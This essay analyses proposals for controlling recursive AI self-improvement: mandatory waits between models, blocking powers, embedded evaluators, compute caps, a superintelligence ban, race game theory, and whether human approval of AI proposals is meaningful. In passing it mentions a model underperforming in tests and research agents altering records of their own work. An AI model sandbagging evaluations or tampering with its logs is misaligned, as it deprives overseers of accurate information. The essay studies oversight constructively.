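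Even if designing and training a model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit the process to 26 hand-offs a year, a 60-day wait to 6 and a 90-day wait to 4, assuming each model must come from the one before it. Real development takes time, so a wait slows it proportionally less. If a company takes 120 days to get from one model to the next and stops all capability research during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%.

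But the company's older models could go on doing research in the meantime. If the new model works s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days adds only:

added time = W × (1 − 1/s)

The old model does part of the work while the new one is idle, so the company loses only the difference between what the two models could do in that time. The formula holds as long as the old model can't finish the successor before the wait ends. The last column of the table assumes that the new model is 1.5 times as fast as the old one.

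| Wait | Most hand-offs in a year | 120-day cycle if research stops | 120-day cycle if an older model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 134 days (+12%) | 125 days (+4%) |
| 60 days | 6 | 180 days (+50%) | 140 days (+17%) |
| 90 days | 4 | 210 days (+75%) | 150 days (+25%) |

So even the longest of these waits would slow a company like today's Anthropic only moderately. If AI took a big leap and a new model were ten times as fast as the old one, a 90-day wait would add 81 days instead of 30. The wait also matters more as cycles get shorter, because the model doing the research can't improve more than four times a year, however quickly the models can work. The comparison with a control rod is therefore fair, since the rule does little in normal operation and most when the process threatens to run away.

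A mandatory wait alone would not prevent full autonomy. A system would still comply if it trained a successor, sat idle for 90 days and then continued without any human input. The wait gives people time to examine the new model, but someone has to use that time and have the power to block the next step.

An inspector would need to know when training finished and which jobs the model worked on afterwards. The finish date is hard to determine because companies train models in stages. A half-finished version may already be good enough to help with research, so the rule would have to cover those versions too. It would also have to cover what the new model writes, because an older model could use training data or a list of promising ideas that the new one had written.

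The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves another gap. Suppose the wait applied to any model that scored at least 5 points higher on some index than the previous model. A company could make three improvements of 4 points each and never wait, although the third model would score 12 points higher than the model it started with. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close that gap.

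### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, notes that Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

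Häggström supports his objection to the 14 days with a rough calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. This assumes that nothing progresses during the waits, which he admits is optimistic. If progress continued at two-thirds of the speed using older models, the gain would be 28 days. With 90-day waits, the original calculation would give about a year and a half, but Amodei isn't willing to adopt those unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do, and preferably abandon the project.

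Amodei responds that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it, The Straits Times reports. The delay does prevent this, but it blocks only the form of self-improvement in which each model goes straight to work on its successor. That is a modest aim, since no model can yet build a successor alone. Two weeks is also very little time to examine a model. METR needed eleven weeks to study the pace of Anthropic's research, which would fit within a 90-day wait but is more than five times as long as the trial.

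Some critics think even the longer wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The table supports his view of the waiting period. His broader claim is too strong, because an agency with the power to block models at set thresholds could use it to stop an acceleration.

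Tech Trenches objects, more practically, that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Information is probably the most useful thing Anthropic could get from the trial. If Anthropic disclosed how many jobs the rule stopped, how many exemptions staff claimed and how often they broke the rule by accident, lawmakers could use those figures when writing a longer rule.

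### Telling safety work from capability work

Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day wait, and Amodei expects the law to have similar, narrow exceptions. These exceptions make sense because the newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in AI systems, including itself. Keeping it out of safety research would waste some of the time gained by waiting.

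Alignment research and capability research can look nearly identical. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning Opus 4.8, it looked for the training data that raised a safety score most. The same procedure would be capability research if the score measured coding instead. An inspector could tell the two apart by checking which score the agents were trying to raise.

That won't settle cases where one result serves both purposes. A model that has learned not to cheat on software tests is safer, but it also writes better software. A rule based on the purpose of the work would permit this research, but companies could easily abuse it by describing almost anything as an attempt to make their models more reliable. A rule based on its effects would forbid some of the most valuable safety research.

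One compromise would be to let the new model do any safety research but keep the results out of its successor's training until the wait ends, unless an evaluator agrees to an exception. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. The evaluator could also take a sample of exempt jobs, remove their stated purposes and ask another expert to classify them. If the expert classified many of them as capability research, the company would have to explain the discrepancy.

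### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety and says no incident prompted it. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and has delayed the full internal deployment of one. The delay in internal deployment is more relevant to RSI than the pause on general release.

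Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also three times as long as the new waiting period. But a company can keep running small experiments while a large training run waits, so Anthropic may have a better training recipe in January than it had in November and make up some of the lost time. Moving people to other work may slow capability research more than delaying the training run. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related teams to safety and security, and that over 100 more are following. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

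Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's stock market prospectus, which on 26 October already disclosed a delay of more than a month, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Anthropic had made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In its August pauses, OpenAI, like Anthropic, chose which work to stop and when to resume it.

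A voluntary delay slows only the company that makes it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Scientific American reported that Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. No delay so far has met either condition.

### Power to block a model

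A legal power to block a model's training or use would take the decision away from the company. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, and suggests CAISI, the AI safety body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, through a defined administrative process.

Most earlier rules focused on the release of models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that such rules don't cover the summer's attacks by unreleased models on Hugging Face and government websites. They want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test AI. The case for this oversight is at least as strong for RSI, which could go through many generations of models without a release.

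Before training, an inspector could check the company's security, its planned methods and computing power, and how its last model behaved, but any judgement about the new model would be a forecast. Once the model is trained, people can test it before it is used internally. A block at that point also applies to the hand-off, so requiring an outsider's agreement then would prevent full autonomy, which a waiting period can't do. Staff could still study a blocked model on a closed set of chips, with people controlling what leaves it. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters.

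Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). They are right about the state of the science, but whether companies would get that approval depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers have to show that a model is safe, the agency would block models whose danger it can't judge, and it would have to withstand a lot of pressure to relent.

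thezvi doubts that the risk assessments would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps a different one as its actual policy. He also supports mandatory testing but worries that the tests would have no teeth.

Anthropic's lobbying gives another reason for doubt. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted. The department would have to persuade a federal judge, and the danger would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. RSI would rarely qualify, because the harm might come from a model several generations later. Amodei's November essay would instead let the agency block models that pose no imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI,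 who agrees with much of the essay, suggests writing the strong bill it describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

A company could try to avoid a block by calling a new model an update to an old one, moving research to a partner, or training a model to just below a threshold and improving it afterwards. A model might also underperform in the test. The agency would need the right to retest a model after any significant change.

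Deciding which companies to cover is another problem. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes the complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation counts a model as frontier if its training took 10^25 calculations. Today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, so the law could burden companies far behind the frontier. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Any fixed threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve, because a later model might need far fewer calculations to reach the same ability.

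### Evaluators inside the company

The rules described so far all depend on somebody knowing what happens inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works there with access close to an employee's. Amodei's model is bank supervision, and the evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. In September he argued that published reports aren't enough because, although Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

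Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, and in October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommends similar steps across the industry.

The most useful records for a limit on RSI would be logs showing which model or person started each job, which chips it used and where the results went. Evaluators could compare these with what researchers tell them. They could also measure how much of the research loop AI runs by itself. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants companies to report this to the government, according to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*. Sarma and colleagues add a reason to protect the logs. AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future models. An agent with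 that access might also be able to alter the records of its own work, unless the company stored them where the agent couldn't reach them.

The arrangement is weaker in practice than on paper. According to thezvi, the companies don't give evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property. For the same reason, much of what METR saw at Anthropic was not made public. An evaluator who answers to a regulator could pass secrets to it without publishing them, as bank supervisors do.

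Staff could avoid scrutiny by not writing things down or by keeping a project on systems that evaluators don't know about. Evaluators may also grow reluctant to upset a company that can withdraw their access, and some critics doubt their independence from the start. Evaluators also can't stop any work unless the law gives that power to them or to the agency they report to.

### Limits on computing power

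Another way to slow RSI would be to limit the computing power that AI may use for research. Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping computing power, but caps have the big advantage that chips are easier to count than abilities. An inspector could meter the computing done in a data centre, compare the total with the centre's power use, and check how the company divided the chips between customers, training runs and experiments.

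A cap could apply to the chips that research agents run on, to the experiments they start, or to both. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the law lets AI-run experiments use 10% of them at any time. The agents would have 10,000 chips, and people would decide how to use the rest. If the agents then made experiments twice as efficient, they could do twice as much research on the same chips. To hold the amount of research steady, the regulator would have to halve the cap. A fixed cap wouldn't prevent acceleration in the simple growth model either, because that model already assumes a fixed stock of chips.

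The easiest way around such a limit would be to have a person approve each experiment. If an employee approved 500 AI-designed experiments a day, the company could call all of them human-run. A cap on all experiments, whoever started them, would avoid disputes over which ones count as human-run, but it would also restrict researchers who use no AI. Companies might also rent chips elsewhere or disguise experiments as work for customers.

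Safety research could have its own allowance, and a regulator could require a minimum. A separate allowance would make it easy to check how much safety and capability research each received, but a company would be tempted to label capability experiments as safety work. Evaluators would still have to look at what the experiments were for.

Some researchers would like to cap the rate of progress directly. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak thinks AI can help people stay in control if monitoring improves quickly enough, but according to thezvi, Barak's approach would need such a cap, and he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. A cap would also be hard to enforce. METR's estimate for Anthropic had such a wide range that a company accused of exceeding a limit of 2 could plausibly deny it.

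### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive proposal on 23 September. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

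The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The day before, President Trump had told the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. When Amodei published his essay in November, Casar replied that people need a ban on AI too powerful to control.

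An inspector would first have to decide what counts as superintelligence. The one-page summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, refers to AI that *exceeds* people across *most* domains. Existing models match people on many tasks, so the summary's wording might ban some of them, while the release's wording might not apply until much later. To enforce the clause about modification, inspectors would have to try improving a model themselves.

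A second definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could test that capability directly, so the agency would have to infer it from simulations and narrower abilities.

A ban on the end result would come too late to control the process if a company discovered only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold. The pause avoids this problem while it lasts. Once the agency published its rules, fully autonomous RSI that stayed short of superintelligence would be legal unless the rules forbade it. Companies could also keep each specialised model below the threshold but combine several into a system that exceeded it, so the agency would have to test whole systems.

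Casar says the bill targets RSI, and he says in the press release that it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The summary has no separate item on this, but the agency could presumably treat it as a dangerous capability and order its removal. That would be very difficult, because a model builds AI by writing code, doing mathematics and interpreting experiments, which are also the abilities that customers pay for and that automated safety research needs. A developer probably couldn't remove this capacity without making the model much worse at everything else. It would be more practical to let models keep the ability and regulate what companies do with it, and the agency would then need much the same logs and evaluators as Amodei's plan.

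## Is it better to wait if waiting is costly and rivals may go ahead?

Any limit that slows recursive self-improvement also delays any good the resulting AI would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. But a delay also gives developers more time to find and fix problems in their models.

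Withholding full autonomy sacrifices less than stopping AI research would, because it gives up only the extra speed of a process without people. If a supervised process would find a cure for some cancer in six years and an unsupervised one in five, supervision delays the cure by a year. Anthropic has argued that faster research won't speed up everything else, since more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", a line Conitzer quotes. Even so, a drug that AI discovers a year later reaches patients a year later, unless it would have spent that year waiting for a place in a trial.

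### Bostrom's case for moving soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it now increases life expectancy if:

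(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. The figure assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In Bostrom's later models, waiting lowers the risk because safety research continues, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. On many of his assumptions, developers should therefore reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This seems to me a good argument against full autonomy in particular, because a process that runs without people could continue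 past the point where a pause would be most useful.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His model may exaggerate how much a short delay would harm people alive now. It assumes a constant risk of death that gives people 40 more years on average, which is 2.5% a year. The actual 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

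Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent. By Bostrom's reasoning, he should be fairly impatient at 58, since older people have less time to wait for a cure. But he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A person's view of how dangerous AI is can easily matter more than how long they have left to live.

### One developer with no rivals

Suppose success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 20% if a developer goes ahead now and 10% if it waits a year, and that waiting reduces the value of success by 3%. These numbers are illustrative, though 3% is close to the yearly death rate Bostrom uses.

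Go now: 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

Wait a year: (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.03) = 0.873

Waiting is better, and would still be better if the delay reduced the value by 10%. It would no longer be better if a year of safety research reduced the risk by less than about 2.5 percentage points, so a developer gains nothing by waiting unless it uses the time for that research.

The table extends the example by assuming that the risk keeps halving every year.

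| Wait | Risk of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.800 |
| 1 year | 10% | 0.873 |
| 2 years | 5% | 0.894 |
| 3 years | 2.5% | 0.890 |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 0.853 |

The best of these waits is two years. After that, waiting longer would remove too little risk to justify the losses from further delay.

### A rival who might not wait

Now suppose that a rival goes ahead during the one-year wait with probability q. The rival runs the same 20% risk, and if it succeeds, the developer that waited keeps only a share k of the value. The expected value of waiting becomes:

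(1 − q) × 0.873 + q × 0.80 × k

Waiting is worse than going now once q passes about 15% if k is 50%, or about 48% if k is 90%. So the case for racing depends as much on how bad it would be to come second as on how likely the rival is to go ahead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei doesn't do enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Someone who thinks factories, energy and alliances would still matter should choose a higher k. Bauschard also asks why anyone would assume the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

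The calculation also assumes that going now stops the rival from taking its own gamble. If the rival is just as likely to go ahead either way, and its 20% risk is independent of the company's own, going now is worth only 0.80 × (1 − 0.20q). With k at 50%, waiting becomes the worse choice once the rival is more than about 23% likely to go ahead. With k at 90%, waiting is always better. Even if the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting is worth 0.72 and going now is worth 0.64, because going now exposes everyone to two gambles. To justify going now on safety grounds, a company therefore needs reason to think that getting there first would stop the others.

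### Conitzer's game

In these examples, the rival's behaviour is just a probability. Conitzer treats the rival as another player making the same choice. Two companies or countries each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. Nobody benefits from the other's process. If the damage adds up, one player's payoffs are:

| | Rival goes ahead | Rival refrains |
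|---|---|---|
| You go ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You refrain | −r | 0 |

Going ahead changes your payoff by 1 − r, whatever your rival does. If r is below 1, each of you does better by going ahead. This doesn't determine whether you both end up better off, which Conitzer works out for three levels of risk.

| Damage r | Best choice for each player | Payoff to each if both go ahead | Payoff to each if both refrain |
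|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Go ahead | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Go ahead | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Refrain | −2 | 0 |

When r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has a reason to go ahead but both would be better off if neither did. When r is 3/2, there is no dilemma, because going ahead hurts you more than it helps you, even if your rival has already done so.

The result changes if a second RSI process adds no risk to the first. That would be the case if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If both players went ahead, each would then get 1 − r. With r at 3/2, you get −1/2 if you both go ahead, but −3/2 if only your rival does. Your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both players refrain and a worse one where both go ahead.

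Conitzer compares this to two people who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. He thinks it would be crazy for each to light candles on the grounds that the other will anyway, so abstaining wouldn't save the house. If they did live this way, he thinks the reason would probably be habit. They used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and neither stopped when the shops began selling only large ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead, and may expect this to continue after the danger has changed.

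A player in this version of the game should refrain if the rival's chance of going ahead is below 1 − 1/r. That threshold is one in three when r is 3/2 and nine in ten when r is 10. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse for a player who expects RSI to cause a catastrophe than for one who expects a modest loss, because the first player needs to be surer that the rival will go ahead.

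Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between damage adding up fully and not adding up at all. His model leaves out some common worries about a race. Both players can collect the full benefit, so it doesn't matter who is first. They also agree about r, whereas a real rival might think the danger is small and go ahead whatever anyone else did.

### What companies say about stopping alone

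In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that AI might improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

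The pressure they describe could fit either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge would help a lot in a Stag Hunt, where each player prefers to refrain if the other does. It wouldn't be enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by going ahead even when it is sure the other will refrain.

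Anthropic once promised never to train a model, even if rivals did, unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this central commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". By June, the company would support a pause only if frontier laboratories in several countries also paused.

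In Conitzer's model, Kaplan's claim is right if the damage isn't cumulative. If it is, one company's restraint helps everyone, including its competitors, by removing one source of danger. Anthropic also behaves as if restraint has value. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended the company's record in October by pointing out that it had held back Mythos for four months and refused to serve companies under Chinese control.

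### How long is the lead?

Whether a rival can overtake during a wait depends mostly on how far behind it is. According to Amodei, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, an American company that waited a year while its rivals continued would almost certainly lose its lead, and on most of the assumptions above it would do better to go ahead. Waiting a few weeks would put its lead at much less risk.

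If a waiting period bound every American company, the only rivals to worry about would be foreign. In the earlier example of a 90-day wait, older models continued the research, so the development cycle lengthened from 120 days to 150. If Chinese companies kept to 120 days, they would take about two and a half years to catch up from six months behind, or about five years from 12 months behind. This assumes a steady pace on both sides and no theft or copying, but it suggests that competition from China is a poor reason to reject a 90-day rule for American companies now, though a much better reason to reject an indefinite pause.

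thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would go on to advance the frontier themselves rather than follow it closely.

Access to chips affects how long the lead lasts. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI, and that American export controls help preserve their substantial advantage in computing power. Stricter controls would give American companies more time, which they could use to be more careful. But the controls might also make China less willing to cooperate. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

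### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Both accounts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither includes a commitment to limit anything.

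Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese presidents would advance their dialogue on AI in Shenzhen the following week. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

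The talks make the race argument slightly weaker than it was in the spring, since both governments now accept that they share some risks. But an incident channel is for reporting that something has gone wrong, and neither government will learn from it whether the other has let a company take people out of its research. A government deciding whether to wait would most want to know that.

### The condemnation of Anthropic

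On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures condemned the company's pursuit of RSI and called on people to "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance" (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The signatories included psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, along with Nobel laureates and Fields Medallists. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that RSI was its "competitive advantage".

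The institute also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety promises and lobbying for weak laws. It points out that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The charge about safety promises is fair, at least for the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to assess, because a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could believe that everyone would be better off stopping and still gain by going ahead. It could therefore be honest in both its warnings and its sales pitch.

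Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. The demand for laws is easier to defend, because such laws would work whichever of Conitzer's games the companies are playing. If Anthropic stopped before such a law existed, the benefit would depend on whether the remaining companies took the same risks anyway.

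Amodei defends staying at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and then gives rivals a reason to copy it. When new employees chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He regards a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

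Whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the race depends on how much its example reduces every company's risk and how much sooner its competition makes them go ahead. Nobody has measured either effect. Suppose that Anthropic's example reduces the risk from 20% to 15%, but its competition makes every company go ahead a year earlier, without a year of research that would have reduced the risk to 10%. By the earlier arithmetic, the world would be slightly worse off with Anthropic in the race, at 0.85 against 0.873. If its example reduced the risk to 12% instead, the world would be slightly better off, at 0.88.

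thezvi objects that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that Amodei never explains how the company would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. This is a good question to put to anyone who cites China as a reason to continue. If the answer is yes, the obstacle is coordination, and they should be working on that. If it is no, they would want to continue even if China stopped.

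### What verification would change

Verification lets rivals check whether each is keeping to an agreed limit. In the example where coming second leaves half the value, a developer that can't see what its rival is doing should wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below 15%. Suppose instead that it might discover the rival's move in time to respond. If it did, it would go ahead itself and get 0.80, as if it had never waited.

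| Chance of discovering the rival's move in time | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of going ahead is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even imperfect verification makes waiting much less risky. It also makes the rival less likely to go ahead, because starting in secret gains it less if others will soon find out. But the calculation assumes a 20% risk, which is probably too low for a developer rushing to respond.

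In a Stag Hunt, verification alone might be enough, because players who can see that their rivals are refraining have no reason to go ahead. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, somebody also has to punish cheating. When r is 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by going ahead, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be worth more than half the benefit of RSI. An American regulator could impose a penalty like that on an American company, but nobody could easily impose one on a government.

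Amodei considers placing evaluators inside companies the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would help American rivals trust one another and could eventually give China some evidence too. At present, a Chinese company deciding whether to match Anthropic's latest delay can't check the delay's dates any better than Tech Trenches can, and it has more to lose by being wrong.

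Full autonomy would be especially hard to verify from a distance. A data centre uses the same chips and about as much electricity whether or not a person approves each successor. Two governments could check a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a promise to keep people in charge of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The two governments could start that work without first agreeing to slow down.

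## Do people still have control if they only approve what AI proposes?

Suppose an AI plans a training run and asks an employee to click "approve". The run can't start without the click, so the process isn't fully autonomous, but the employee may control very little. Three questions separate meaningful human control from a formal sign-off:

1. Does the person understand the choice well enough to explain it without asking the AI that proposed it?
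2. Do they have time to find a reason to refuse, at a point where refusing still makes a difference?
3. If they refuse, does the work stop?

Legal commentary in the National Law Review similarly suggests that a firm should name a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous system, someone who has the authority to pause it and understands it well enough to know when to do so. Broker-dealers already have to name the people who supervise their automated systems.

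People who approve an AI's proposals lose control if they lack the understanding to judge them, the time to review them, or the power to refuse them. An engineer may understand every proposal but receive 400 a day, too many to review properly. A board may have months to decide and full power to refuse, but not understand the proposal. An embedded evaluator may have the understanding and the time, but no power to stop anything.

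Even someone who passes all three tests has only a veto. If the AI writes every option, a person can reject the bad ones but may never hear of a better one. To control the direction of research, people also need to be able to make their own proposals.

### Does review keep up?

The best evidence comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

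The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, mostly as people gained experience with the tools. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
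| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since a good change may need no comment. Reviewers had not given up, as they wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and those changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The company also did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and give little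 information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

So reading less may have done this company little harm. That is less reassuring for AI research, where the most worrying faults are those that people don't notice and therefore don't undo.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that review has also thinned in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traces of AI use and by 54% on other changes. But people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces. Review was thinnest for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. The share of their changes with any human review fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects.

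### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, is hard to notice when the machine is usually right. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are bad. A reviewer who approves everything makes 10 mistakes. A careful reviewer who catches 8 of the bad changes but wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones makes about 22. The first reviewer looks better if we only count mistakes, even though the second prevented most of the harm.

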